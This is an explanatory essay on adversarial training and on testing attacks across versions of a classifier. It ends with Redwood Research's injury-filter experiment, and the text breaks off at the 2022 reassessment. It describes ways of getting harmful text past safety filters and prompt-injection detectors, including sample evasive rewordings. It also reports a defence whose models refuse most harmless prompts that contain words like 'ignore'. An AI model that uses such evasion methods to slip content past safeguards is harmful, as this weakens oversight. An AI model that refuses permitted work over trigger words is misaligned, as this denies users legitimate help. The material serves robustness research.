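# Does adversarial training repair a classifier without creating new failures? Testing attacks across model versions

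## Adversarial training and the ways a repair can go wrong

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning classifier more reliable. People or programs search for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and its developers then train it on those inputs. The method began with image recognition in the early 2010s, and developers now also apply it to filters that screen text for harmful content. After training, the classifier gets most of those inputs right. It is harder to tell whether it has fewer failures overall, because training that changes its answer on one input also changes its answers on others.

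A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a filter that blocks threats on a messaging service gives each message a score between 0 and 1, which estimates how likely the message is to be a threat, and blocks it if the score exceeds a threshold. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) uses the same approach to protect AI agents that read web pages and e-mail. Its filter scores every sentence and deletes those that score above the threshold before the agent reads the rest.

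Such a filter can let a threat through (a false negative) or block a harmless message (a false positive). *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a blocked question about how to "kill" a computer process. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces false negatives but adds false positives, without changing what the classifier has learned. A filter that blocks every message has no false negatives. To judge whether retraining has repaired a filter, one therefore also needs to know how many harmless messages it blocks before and after.

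### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone built or searched for because the classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network mislabel photographs by altering them so slightly that a person could hardly see the change. For text, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, define an adversarial sample as a rewording of a correctly labeled sample that keeps the meaning but gets the wrong label. The cases they collect include an insult with a few letters swapped for look-alikes from other alphabets, and "I want to kill you" reworded as "I would love to send you to heaven today", which a hate-speech detector fails to flag.

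Most work on images limits how much an attacker may change the original, commonly by requiring that no pixel change by more than a fixed amount, written ε. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a fast attack of this kind. The attack works out which direction of change in each pixel increases the network's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. An ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that a well-known network gave to a photograph. A change that small cannot alter what the image shows, so researchers can reuse the original's true label.

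Unrestricted attacks drop the limit on perturbation size. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which an attacker could submit any image. An attack counted if every human judge agreed that the image plainly showed a bird (or a bicycle) while the model confidently gave the other answer. Small-perturbation examples are a subset of these, as *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) points out, but in the larger space evaluators can no longer copy the true label from a test set. Papers define the term differently. *SCOOTER* (2025) applies it only to altered versions of images that the model had classified correctly, and requires that people not notice the alteration. The broader definition from Brown and colleagues is the one that fits a text filter, since an attacker who wants to send a threat can write it however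 he likes.

Fixed distances are poorly suited to text. Liu and colleagues observe that text is discrete and that two sentences can have different meanings even when the numbers a model uses to represent them are close. Inserting the word "not" may turn a threat into a reassurance, and a threat may keep its meaning even after every word is rewritten.

### Two forms of adversarial training

The first form builds the attack into every training step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a minimum outside and a maximum inside:

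$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's adjustable parameters, x for an input, y for its true label, S for the set of changes the attacker may make, and L for the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner problem is to find the change δ that most increases the current classifier's loss. The outer problem is to adjust θ to reduce the resulting loss, averaged over the data. Since nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss and moves the result back into S if it has left. For small colour photographs, they took seven steps per attack.

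If the inner search were perfect and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted attack could succeed. In practice, the network's robustness depends on how good the search is. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues and a large ε, it overfitted to the narrow range of examples that method produces, and the many-step attack still defeated it.

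The second form works in rounds. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, followed it with a filter for descriptions of injury in fiction. Attackers search for failures of the current classifier, people check the true label of whatever they find, and the developers train a new classifier on all the data gathered so far. Each classifier in the resulting series is a version. Each round also leaves behind an attack set, the valid adversarial examples found against one particular version. (The min-max form leaves nothing of the sort unless someone saves it, because its attacks serve for a single training step and the next step makes new ones.)

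Rounds suit unrestricted attacks because a person can judge a text that no formula can label. But they are slow, and people find only a small part of a version's failure set, which is everything it gets wrong, whether or not anyone has found it. Ziegler and colleagues say adversarial training should work if the attacks sufficiently cover the space of catastrophic inputs. Attacks can easily fall short of this. Chai and colleagues note that defences for text usually address only one level (characters, words or whole sentences), so a detector may do very well against misspellings and very badly against paraphrase.

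The two forms overlap. Liu and colleagues alternate between updating their filter and making new attacks, and they use a single parameter to set how much weight the attacks get against the ordinary training data. They tried attacks computed directly on the numerical representation of a sentence, which need not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and plain paraphrases written by a language model. Both gave nearly the same balance of safety and usefulness, though the paraphrases did slightly better. This is some evidence that an imperfect inner search can still teach a text filter something general.

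### Transfer, replay and fresh attacks

An attack made for one model often works on another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer between small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Images built to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units in 20.3% of cases. Images built for the smaller network fooled the larger one in 6.6% of cases. Larger random noise fooled neither network, so distortion alone does not explain the transfer. The difference between the two rates is less well established, because the images made for the larger network were slightly more distorted.

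Goodfellow and colleagues reported an early case of transfer between a model and its own adversarially trained successor. The successor had an error rate of 19.6% on attacks made against the original, while the original had an error rate of 40.9% on attacks made against the successor. Adversarial training had therefore removed most of the original's failures, and many of the failures found in the successor were also present in the original. However, attacks made against the successor itself produced an error rate of only 17.9%, slightly lower than the transferred attacks did. Attacks designed for the successor should have worked better than transferred ones, which suggests that the one-step search was missing some of its failures.

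Because attacks can transfer between models, a tester can examine a retrained classifier in two ways, by replaying stored attacks already found against other models or by running a fresh attack, a new search for failures aimed at the version under test. Replay takes little effort, is repeatable, and shows whether known failures have gone, but it reveals little about failures nobody has found. The contest rules of Brown and colleagues used both methods. A defence had to withstand every adversarial example submitted so far to qualify, and then survive 90 days of new attacks to win the main prize.

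A hardened classifier can score much higher against attacks made for another network than against attacks made for itself. Mądry and colleagues' hardened photograph classifier correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered images and 86.0% of images altered by many-step attacks made for an ordinarily trained copy of the network. A tester with only those attacks would have thought the problem nearly solved. Attacks of the same kind lowered accuracy to 64.2% when made for a second hardened copy, and to 50.0% when made for the classifier itself.

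The pattern in those 2017 figures persists in text filters. Liu and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter that looks for instructions attackers hide in the text an AI agent reads. On one benchmark, a stock attack text never got past it, but when a program rewrote the attack by trial and error against the defended agent, 26.7% of attempts succeeded. Against an agent with no defence, the rewritten attacks did slightly worse than the stock text (52.5% against 59.6%), so the rewriting had made them better at beating that filter rather than better attacks in general.

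### Four outcomes of a retraining round

Suppose someone sends the message "Your brakes won't be working on the drive home." This is a threat that contains no violent words. The filter's threshold is 0.50, and the filter goes through two rounds of retraining. The scores below are invented.

| What happened | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure is repaired | 0.12, passes | 0.93, blocked | 0.95, blocked |
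| The failure survives | 0.12, passes | 0.21, passes | 0.34, passes |
| An earlier repair is undone | 0.12, passes | 0.93, blocked | 0.27, passes |
| A new failure appears | 0.81, blocked | 0.88, blocked | 0.19, passes |

In a successful repair, an attacker finds a threatening message that the classifier allows, a labeller marks it as a threat, and the next version blocks it. The failure survives if, for example, the attackers wrote only about knives and guns, so the training data contained nothing like sabotage. The message's score then rises slightly but stays below the threshold. A repair might be undone if developers, trying to reduce false positives, add to the training data thousands of harmless messages from a garage telling customers that their brakes are not ready. A new failure might appear if version 1 blocked the message because of a crude pattern that happened to work, and later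 training replaced that pattern with a narrower one fitted to the attacks.

This scheme extends one that Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) set out in *Positive-Congruent Training* for updates to image classifiers. They call an input that goes from wrong to right a positive flip, and one that goes from right to wrong a negative flip. The last two rows of the table are both negative flips from version 2 to version 3. Distinguishing the undone repair from the new failure requires the record of version 1, so a test of two neighbouring versions is not enough. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) applies the same idea to inputs under attack, using the term robustness negative flip when no attack on an input succeeded against the old model but one succeeds against the new.

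Some negative flips are to be expected from any retraining, adversarial or not. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of one image network that differed only in their random starting values. Each classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but the two differed on 10.4% of the images. Swapping one copy for the other would therefore turn a right answer into a wrong one on roughly one image in twenty, without changing the accuracy. A round of adversarial training retrains the model on the old data plus some new data, and *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) found that this kind of retraining also produces a high rate of negative flips.

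A repair can also be narrower than it looks. Version 2 may block the stored message about the brakes but pass "Shame if your brakes went on the way home." Replaying the stored message would show a repair, and only a fresh attack would find the similar message that still passes.

New failures may also be false positives, which a set of successful attacks cannot reveal because it contains only threats that got through. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) examined language models trained to resist smuggled instructions and found that one such defence, StruQ, made them refuse about 70% of harmless samples containing words like "ignore" or "override", including a note on how to ignore whitespace when comparing two files. The test had only 61 samples and concerned models trained to defend themselves rather than a separate filter, but an effect this large is hard to attribute to chance. Separate filters can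 show a similar sensitivity. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), the Granite filter's false-positive rate on harmless prompts rose from 1.77% with one suspicious word to 10.62% with three, although that comparison does not show that adversarial training was the cause.

How much any of this matters depends on the balance between repairs and additions. Let F be the number of failures in some large, fixed collection of threats. Suppose each round repairs a fraction r of them and adds a failures, counting both undone repairs and new ones. After the round there are

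$$F_{\text{next}} = (1-r)\,F + a$$

failures. If a equals rF, the round has removed as many as it added and F does not move. If a is smaller but stays constant, F falls for a while and then levels off at a/r. With 1,000 failures at the start, half of them repaired each round and 100 added, the count runs 600, 400, 300, 250 and settles towards 200, however many rounds follow. With nothing added it runs 500, 250, 125 and keeps halving. (A constant r is generous, since the failures that remain are probably the ones that are hardest to find.)

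A floor of 200 may be acceptable for a filter whose occasional lapses do little harm. It would defeat the purpose in the systems Ziegler and colleagues had in mind, where a single failure could be catastrophic. The first few rounds look encouraging whether or not the count later levels off, so an early fall is weak evidence about where it will end. It helps to know whether the failures that remain in a late version were already there in the early ones. Developers can check this by running the attacks found against each version on all the others.

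## How the cross-version test works and what can be inferred from it

In a cross-version test, attackers search for failures in each version of a classifier separately. The developers then run every version on all the attacks found and record the error rates in a cross-version matrix, with a row for each version and a column for each attack set. If later versions resist the attacks found against earlier ones, but earlier versions fail on the attacks found against later ones, then most of the failures found in the later versions existed before the retraining.

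### Running the test

The developers start by freezing every version, including its threshold. They should set the thresholds so that every version blocks about the same share of harmless messages, because a lower threshold would make a version look more robust than it is.

Attackers then search for failures in each frozen version, including the oldest. The test can't reuse the attacks gathered during training, because the developers trained the later versions on them. A low error rate on those attacks might mean only that a version had memorised them.

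Each version should receive equal effort. Ziegler and colleagues equalised the time spent on each version rather than the number of attacks. They note that with equal numbers of attacks, differences in how well particular contractors did against particular versions might have biased the measurement. They assigned each contractor a version at random for the day, without saying which one it was. Spending a whole day on one version gave a contractor the chance to learn tricks that worked on it.

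Next, people other than the attacker confirm the true label of each text. Ziegler and colleagues had two other contractors label each one, with a third to settle disagreements. Without this step, the matrix exaggerates transfer. Suppose 10 of 100 supposed threats are really harmless, and half of the 90 genuine ones fool an older version. The older version also correctly passes the 10 harmless texts, but the matrix counts them as errors, so measured transfer is 55% instead of 50%.

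Finally, the developers run every version on every attack set. This takes very little time compared with finding the attacks. With four versions and 500 attacks found against each, a computer makes 8,000 classifications, which is quick. If each attack takes half an hour to find, people need 1,000 hours to find all 2,000.

The matrix for three versions of a threat filter might look like this (the error rates are invented):

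| | Attacks on version 1 | Attacks on version 2 | Attacks on version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 100% | 94% | 90% |
| Version 2 | 30% | 100% | 93% |
| Version 3 | 11% | 34% | 100% |

Each column compares versions on the same texts. The attacks on version 1 fool version 2 in 30% of cases and version 3 in 11%. Comparisons along a row are less reliable because the attack sets may differ in difficulty.

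The error rates on the diagonal are 100% by construction, because attackers submit only texts that the version under attack gets wrong. A filter with three failures would have the same error rate there as a filter with three million. The diagonal therefore gives no information about how good a version is, and developers should leave it out of any average. In the example, version 3 has an average error rate of 48% with the diagonal and about 23% without it.

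### Forward and backward transfer

For any two versions, the matrix supplies two useful numbers. Forward transfer, f, is the share of attacks on the earlier version that also fool the later one. Backward transfer, b, is the share of attacks on the later version that also fool the earlier one. Write F₁ and F₂ for the failure sets of the two versions, and A₁ and A₂ for the attack sets found against them. Then

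$$f = \frac{|A_1 \cap F_2|}{|A_1|}, \qquad b = \frac{|A_2 \cap F_1|}{|A_2|}$$

where the vertical bars count the texts in a set. In the example, f between versions 1 and 2 is 30% and b is 94%. Low f together with high b is called one-way transfer.

Every text in A₂ fools the later version. Those that also fool the earlier version are old failures that the retraining left in place, and the rest are new. So the share of the failures found that are new is 1 − b, here 6%.

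It is tempting to conclude that 6% of all the later version's failures are new. That follows only if the attackers were equally likely to find each failure, and they never are. Let w(x) be the relative chance that an attacker working against the later version finds the failure x. What 1 − b really estimates is

$$1-b \;\approx\; \frac{\sum_{x \in F_2 \setminus F_1} w(x)}{\sum_{x \in F_2} w(x)}$$

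The numerator sums over the new failures and the denominator over all failures. Suppose the later version has 320 failures, of which 20 are new. For this same set of failures, 1 − b varies with how easy the new ones are to find relative to the old ones. If all are equally easy to find, 1 − b is about 6%. If the new ones are ten times easier to find, they count as 200 against 300 old ones, and 1 − b rises to 40%. If they are ten times harder to find, they count as 2 against 300, and 1 − b falls below 1%.

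The way attackers search for failures could raise or lower the figure. Someone who has spent months attacking earlier versions will probably start with the tricks that used to work, and so find mainly old failures. A program that repeatedly adjusts an input to lower the later version's score may instead find a weakness that only this version has.

Backward transfer also concerns fixed texts. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* instead counts robustness negative flips by running a new search around the same original input for each model.

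### What four hypotheses predict

Retraining might affect the failure set in several ways, and each would produce a different pattern in the matrix. The table shows idealised transfer rates for versions one and two steps apart. In the nested case, each round repairs 70% of the remaining failures.

| Hypothesis | Forward, one step | Forward, two steps | Backward, one step | Backward, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
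| Nested failure sets | 30% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Replacement | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cycling, with a return every second version | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| No change | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Failure sets are nested if each version fails only on texts that the previous version also failed on, so retraining removes failures without adding any. Under replacement, each round of retraining repairs the old failures but creates an equal number of new ones, so an attack works only on the version it was made for. Each new version would then be as easy to beat as the last, even though replaying old attacks would show a complete repair.

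With cycling, old failures return, as when the harmless garage messages undid the filter's repair for threats about brakes. In this case, an attack on version 1 would fail against version 2 but succeed against version 3. If retraining has not changed the failures attackers find, every attack works on every version.

Real matrices will mix these patterns. The invented matrix above is mostly nested, with a few additions at each step. If the developers kept only two versions, cycling and replacement look identical, because nobody can tell whether the failures that disappeared would have come back.

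### Time-shift experiments in biology

Biologists use the same design to study how hosts and parasites evolve in response to each other. In a time-shift experiment, they test parasites from one date on hosts from the same date and from earlier and later dates. This works well with microbes, because laboratories can freeze them and revive them later. The hosts correspond to versions of a classifier and the parasites to attack sets.

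Buckling and Rainey (2002), in *Antagonistic coevolution between a bacterium and a bacteriophage*, studied a bacterium and a virus that infects it. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues (2008), in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, report that viruses from the bacteria's past infected them less well than viruses from the same time did, and viruses from their future infected them better. This is expected in an arms race, in which both sides keep accumulating useful mutations. Gandon and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on water fleas and their bacterial parasites, revived from layers of pond sediment that spanned about 30 years. The parasites were best at infecting fleas of their own time and did worse against fleas from the past or the future. That fits fluctuating selection, in which the common types of host and parasite alternate and resistance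 gained at one time is lost at another.

Over short intervals the two processes look alike. Gandon and colleagues show this with a simple model in which one host gene and one parasite gene rise and fall in frequency like waves. Leaving out a factor for samples that span a stretch of time, the parasites' average success is

$$W(D) = \tfrac{1}{2} + A A' \cos\!\left(C - \frac{2\pi D}{T}\right)$$

Here D is the time by which the parasites postdate the hosts, T is the length of a full cycle, A and A′ are the sizes of the two waves, and C is the parasites' lag behind the hosts. For small D the curve rises, as it would in an arms race. If the biologists take samples exactly one cycle apart, W(T) equals W(0), and nothing appears to have changed. To detect a cycle, they need samples at several intervals over a long period.

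Even a real arms race may not last. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) reports that fluctuating selection persisted and became more important over time, and suggests that this may be common where the ability to resist or infect many types reduces fitness in other ways. This is a reason not to assume that a nested pattern in the first three versions of a classifier will continue through the next ten, though it is not evidence about classifiers.

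The analogy is imperfect because the parasites evolve too, so a later virus may be better at infecting bacteria in general. Human attackers can also improve between attacking version 1 in January and version 3 in June. Attacking all the frozen versions over the same period, in random order, avoids this problem.

### Why high backward transfer is not a measure of success

Suppose version 1 of the threat filter has 1,000 failures in a pool of 10,000 possible threats. Attackers pick threats from the pool at random and take one minute to try each, so they find a failure every 10 minutes on average. The table shows three possible results of retraining.

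| Case | Repaired | Old failures left | Added | Total left | f | b | Minutes per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 20 | 320 | 30% | 94% | 31 |
| B | 950 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5% | 50% | 100 |
| C | 100 | 900 | 0 | 900 | 90% | 100% | 11 |

Because the attackers sample uniformly, we can calculate *f* and *b* directly from the failure counts. If *s* of the 1,000 old failures survive and retraining adds *a* new ones, then *f* = *s*/1,000 and *b* = *s*/(*s* + *a*). In case A, *s* = 300 and *a* = 20, so *f* = 300/1,000 = 30% and *b* = 300/320 = 94%.

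Case B leaves the fewest failures and has the lowest b. Its b is low partly because the retraining repaired all but 50 of the old failures, so the 50 new ones make up half the total. If the retraining had repaired all 1,000 old failures and added one new one, b would be zero. Case C has a b of 100%, but the filter is almost as bad as before. An unretrained version would also have a b of 100%.

So b measures the origin of the failures that attackers still find. It does not measure the size of the failure set or coverage, which is how much of that set the training attacks represent. In case C, b is at its maximum even though the training attacks evidently taught the filter little about the other failures. Knowing the origin of the remaining failures helps developers decide what to do next. In case C they need more or better training data, and in case B they should also find out what in the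 retraining is causing new failures.

Forward transfer helps, since 1 − f is the share of old failures repaired. Under uniform sampling, one can go further and divide one number by the other. Both have the surviving old failures on top, so

$$\frac{f}{b} = \frac{|F_2|}{|F_1|}$$

This ratio is 0.32 for case A, 0.10 for case B and 0.90 for case C, which is exactly the size of each new failure set relative to the old one. The ratio is reliable only if the attacks sample failures uniformly. If the 20 new failures in case A were ten times easier to find than the old ones, b would be 60% and the ratio would be 0.50. The developers would then think that half as many failures remained as before, when the true figure is about a third.

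Search time measures reliability more directly. Ziegler and colleagues proposed recording how hard it is to find a new adversarial example, as well as the failure rate on adversarial data. In the table above, the time per failure ranks the cases correctly. Combined with b, it also gives the absolute number of new failures. In 1,000 minutes, attackers would find about 32 failures in case A (2 new), 10 in case B (5 new), and 90 in case C (none new). Retraining added more failures in case B than in case A but still produced a better filter.

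Timed searches are necessarily fresh attacks, because replaying stored ones cannot show how easily someone would find the failures that remain.

The matrix doesn't measure failures that the attackers don't look for. If all the attackers write in English, every version of a filter might miss every threat written in Welsh without any effect on f, b or the time per failure. To find such failures, developers need attackers with different habits and methods.

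### Old and new security holes in OpenBSD

Software developers face a similar question when people keep finding security holes in a program the developers have been repairing for years. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They collected 140 vulnerabilities discovered between May 1998 and November 2005, a period covering fifteen versions. For each one, they read back through older source code to identify the version that introduced it. Eighty-seven of the 140, or 62%, were already present in the first of the fifteen versions.

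Ozment and Schechter conclude that old code accounted for most of the vulnerabilities because it accounted for most of the code. At least 61% of the lines in the last version dated from the first. The number of vulnerabilities in the old code therefore does not, on its own, show that it was worse than the new code.

We can also calculate something close to b from their table of when each vulnerability appeared and when someone found it. People found 135 vulnerabilities after the second version was released. Of these, 127 (94%) were already in the version before the one current at the time, but only 82 (61%) were in the first version. Each release added few of the vulnerabilities that people found while it was current, yet over fourteen releases the additions came to 39% of the total. Developers of a classifier with many versions should calculate b against the first version as well as the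 previous one, because many new failures can accumulate even if b is 94% at every step.

The number of original vulnerabilities reported fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The supply may have been running out, or fewer people may have been looking. Ozment and Schechter point out that vulnerability reports do not record how many people searched, for how long or with what skill. They suggest that estimates of the cost of finding a vulnerability may be more valuable than the rate of reports. Testers who pay and time their own attackers can measure this cost.

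In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. Ozment and Schechter argue in response that the database he used may not record when out-of-date versions of a program also had a vulnerability, which would make an old flaw look new. A classifier's developers could make the same mistake if they attacked only the latest version and assumed that any failure they hadn't seen before was new.

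Later data largely support the more optimistic view of OpenBSD. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the study to 22 years and 263 vulnerabilities. Each release inherited most of its vulnerabilities from the one before, but the number per line of code fell almost continuously, mainly because people kept repairing the system. The density in newly written code fluctuated widely, and Shi and colleagues conclude that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code.

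A flaw in a line of code stays there until someone changes the code, and a reader can trace when it was introduced. Retraining can alter every parameter of a classifier at once, so developers can't trace a flaw this way. To find out whether the old version had the same flaw, they have to keep that version and run it on the text.

### Sampling error

The attackers find only a sample of each version's failures, so f and b are estimates. If k of n attacks transfer, the estimate is k/n and its standard error is roughly

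$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p = \frac{k}{n}$$

This approximation works poorly when p is close to 0 or 1, which is where b often lies. Ziegler and colleagues used a Bayesian interval instead. They started by treating every error rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the results. After k transfers in n attacks, this gives a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k + 1, and its middle 95% is the interval.

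If 94 of 100 attacks transfer, the 95% confidence interval for the transfer rate is about 87% to 97%, so between 3% and 13% of the failures found could be new. If 19 of 20 transfer, the interval is 76% to 99%. This excludes the possibility that most of the failures found are new, but almost a quarter of them still could be.

Suppose that every one of the n attacks transfers. The estimate of the new share is then zero, but new failures may still exist. If their true share is p and the attacks are independent, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound with 95% confidence, one finds the p for which this chance is 5%:

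$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If 50 attacks include no new failures, the share of failures that are new could still be as high as about 6%. If 300 attacks include none, the upper bound falls to 1%. In case C, where 900 failures remain, 1% would be nine new failures.

The bound takes longer to obtain as the classifier improves. At the search times given above, finding 50 failures takes about 9 hours in case C and 83 hours in case B. A developer with a fixed amount of search time will therefore know least about where the best version's failures came from.

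The formula also assumes that the attacks are independent, which is often badly wrong. An attacker who gets a threat through by phrasing it as a weather forecast may submit thirty more weather forecasts. If 300 attacks are variations on ten ideas, and all the variations on each idea transfer or fail together, the real sample size is ten, and the upper bound on the new share rises from 1% to 26%. Ozment and Schechter had the same problem with vulnerabilities, because someone who finds a badly written piece of code may report several flaws in it at once. They counted closely related vulnerabilities found within a few days of each other as one. Developers can do the same with attacks that share an idea, or calculate their intervals by resampling whole groups of attacks instead of single texts.

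## An experiment with human attackers and four versions of an injury classifier

In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had people attack four versions of a text filter and tested the attacks across versions. The last version resisted most of the attacks made for the earlier ones, and most of the attacks made for the last version also worked on the earlier ones. Ziegler and colleagues, who reported the experiment, took this as a sign that the last version's failures were "largely preexisting". That September the team published a more pessimistic account of the project, which casts doubt on how much the retraining had repaired but does not undermine most of that inference.

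### The filter and its four versions

The classifier screened the output of a story generator, a language model that the team had fine-tuned on fan fiction. Given three sentences of a story, the generator produced a fourth. If the classifier gave the new sentence too high a probability of introducing an injury, the system discarded it and generated another, stopping after 100 attempts. An injury to a living person or animal counted if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness, death, and the news that an injury already mentioned was worse than it had seemed also counted. The injury could be unstated if the most natural reading of the text implied it.

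Ziegler and colleagues gathered adversarial texts for training in three ways. Contractors wrote some from scratch on a web page that showed the classifier's score for their text. GPT-3, a much larger language model, then paraphrased these, and people labelled the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. Later, contractors rewrote existing descriptions of injuries using software that suggested changes. The team named each version after the newest kind of text in its training data.

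| Version | Adversarial texts in training data | Threshold for blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0.174% |
| +manual | 1,492 | 0.208% |
| +paraphrases | 14,006 | 0.174% |
| +tool-assisted | 18,910 | 0.18% |

The baseline was trained on 166,210 labelled texts, about 10% of them injurious. For each later version, the team replaced ordinary texts with an equal number of adversarial ones, so that no version had more data than another. Even in the last version, adversarial texts made up only 11% of the total.

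Each version started as a fresh copy of the same pretrained network, DeBERTa-v3-large, which has 304 million parameters. The team trained each copy on all the data gathered up to its stage. A network that is updated only on new attacks can forget what it learned from old ones, but the last version here trained on the manual examples alongside the newest rewrites. Later training was therefore unlikely to undo earlier repairs, and we can infer little from the result about a filter whose developers keep updating one network on only the latest attacks.

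Each version of the classifier blocked any sentence to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. Such a strict threshold was workable because a story can continue in many harmless ways. For each version, the team chose the strictest threshold at which readers still liked the filtered sentences almost as much as unfiltered ones. In the final check, readers preferred the filtered sentence in 49.2% to 49.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

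### The final attack

Contractors attacked all four versions over 14 days, each working on one randomly chosen version a day without knowing which. They started with a text that described an injury and tried to bring its score below the threshold without removing the injury. The software highlighted the words that most influenced the score. When a contractor clicked on a word, the software offered replacements that another language model rated as plausible in that place, sorted by how much each would lower the score.

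One recorded attack on the +manual version took 23 minutes and began with a character looking through binoculars at some rubble and saying he thought he would have to search over a hundred bodies in one building. The classifier scored this text at 67%. A first batch of suggested changes, which turned the binoculars into a rifle, lowered the score to 27%, and a second lowered it to 6.6%. The contractor then added a clause by hand, which raised the score to 11%, and went back to the suggestions. The submitted text scored 0.2%, just under the threshold, but the speaker was now "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies", and it was no longer clear whether anyone in the story was dead.

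The contractors produced 1,584 rewrites, and labellers judged 84% of them injurious, so about 1,330 were valid attacks. A valid attack took 13 minutes on average against the baseline and 26 against the last version, with the other two in between. If contractors spent equal time on each version, they spent roughly 80 to 115 hours per version and produced roughly 190 to 270 valid attacks against the last one. If those attacks were independent, a transfer rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but the real margin is wider because contractors reused the same few ideas.

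### Attacks transferred mainly in one direction

On each attack set, later versions had lower error rates than earlier ones, excluding the version the contractors had targeted. The +tool-assisted version was robust to attacks made against its three predecessors. Attacks made against the +tool-assisted version worked nearly as well on those predecessors. Ziegler and colleagues showed the rates in a bar chart and described them only in these general terms.

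This is one-way transfer, and it is evidence against both replacement and cycling. The strength of the evidence from high backward transfer depends on how the contractors worked. It is stronger because the software computed its suggestions from the scores of the version under attack, yet the resulting texts still fooled the other versions. However, contractors had already produced thousands of rewrites for the training data, and may have found mainly old failures out of habit. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied attackers for the project, described two of their tricks. In one, the writer explains that something must happen to prevent an injury and then reports that it did not happen. For example, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The other was poetic description, such as "wine-colored wetness" for blood.

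Old failures may also persist because all four versions started from the same pretrained network. Ziegler and colleagues thought many of the classifiers' mistakes came from the limited abilities of a small model. If that network cannot infer what happened to Jackie's legs, a few thousand extra examples may not fix the problem, and every version may miss the injury. Backward transfer could be high for that reason alone, and a more capable network might have a different mixture of old and new failures.

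### Search time and ordinary stories

The average time per attack rose from 13 minutes (95% interval 12 to 14) to 26 minutes (24 to 29). In a smaller trial without the rewriting software, contractors took 20 minutes per attack against the baseline (16 to 24) and 44 minutes against the last version (31 to 67). Retraining about doubled the time needed in both cases. That is a small gain for a filter meant never to fail, since a contractor with the software still needs only 26 minutes per attack.

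The retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. The team drew 100,033 new sentences from the generator, and labellers judged 2,447 of them injurious. The +manual version missed 3 of these, while the baseline and the other two versions missed 2 each. With counts this low, the true miss rates could differ several-fold without the test detecting it. A version that misses 2 of 2,447 could have a miss rate as high as 0.3%.

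Ziegler and colleagues list the missed texts, and together they form a very small cross-version matrix of their own.

| What the text implies | Baseline | +manual | +paraphrases | +tool-assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of a "past life" implies an earlier death | missed | missed | missed | missed |
| A character named Alex died forgotten | missed | missed | missed | blocked |
| Someone must stay the night, so a wound may be worse than it seemed | blocked | missed | blocked | blocked |
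| Logan "didn't look so good" when last seen | blocked | blocked | blocked | missed |

One of the last version's two misses was an old failure and the other was new. Two texts are far too few for an estimate, and the new failure is ambiguous because Logan may only have been drunk. But both turned up in a random sample, so the attackers' habits didn't influence them. The proportion of new failures in ordinary text could be quite different from the proportion among the contractors' attacks.

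The random sample was narrow because a sorting mistake left the generator trained mostly on stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. Filan raised this with Ziegler, the paper's first author, in the August 2022 podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, and Ziegler agreed that the test might cover only a very particular kind of injury.

The four versions blocked similar shares of harmless sentences, between 24.5% and 27.8%, so a general tendency to block more can't explain the last version's resistance to attacks. Most of these false positives were common to all four versions, though each version also had some of its own. The last version may have been slightly more cautious, since it rejected all 100 proposed sentences for 13 of 5,000 story openings, compared with 4 for the baseline. These numbers are too small to settle whether the retraining was responsible.

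### The September 2022 reassessment

Ziegler posts on the LessWrong forum as dmz. dmz (2022), in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project [Redwood Research]*, regretted on the team's behalf the positive tone of the original announcement. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and the project had fallen well short. The post also reported two findings made after the paper's publication.

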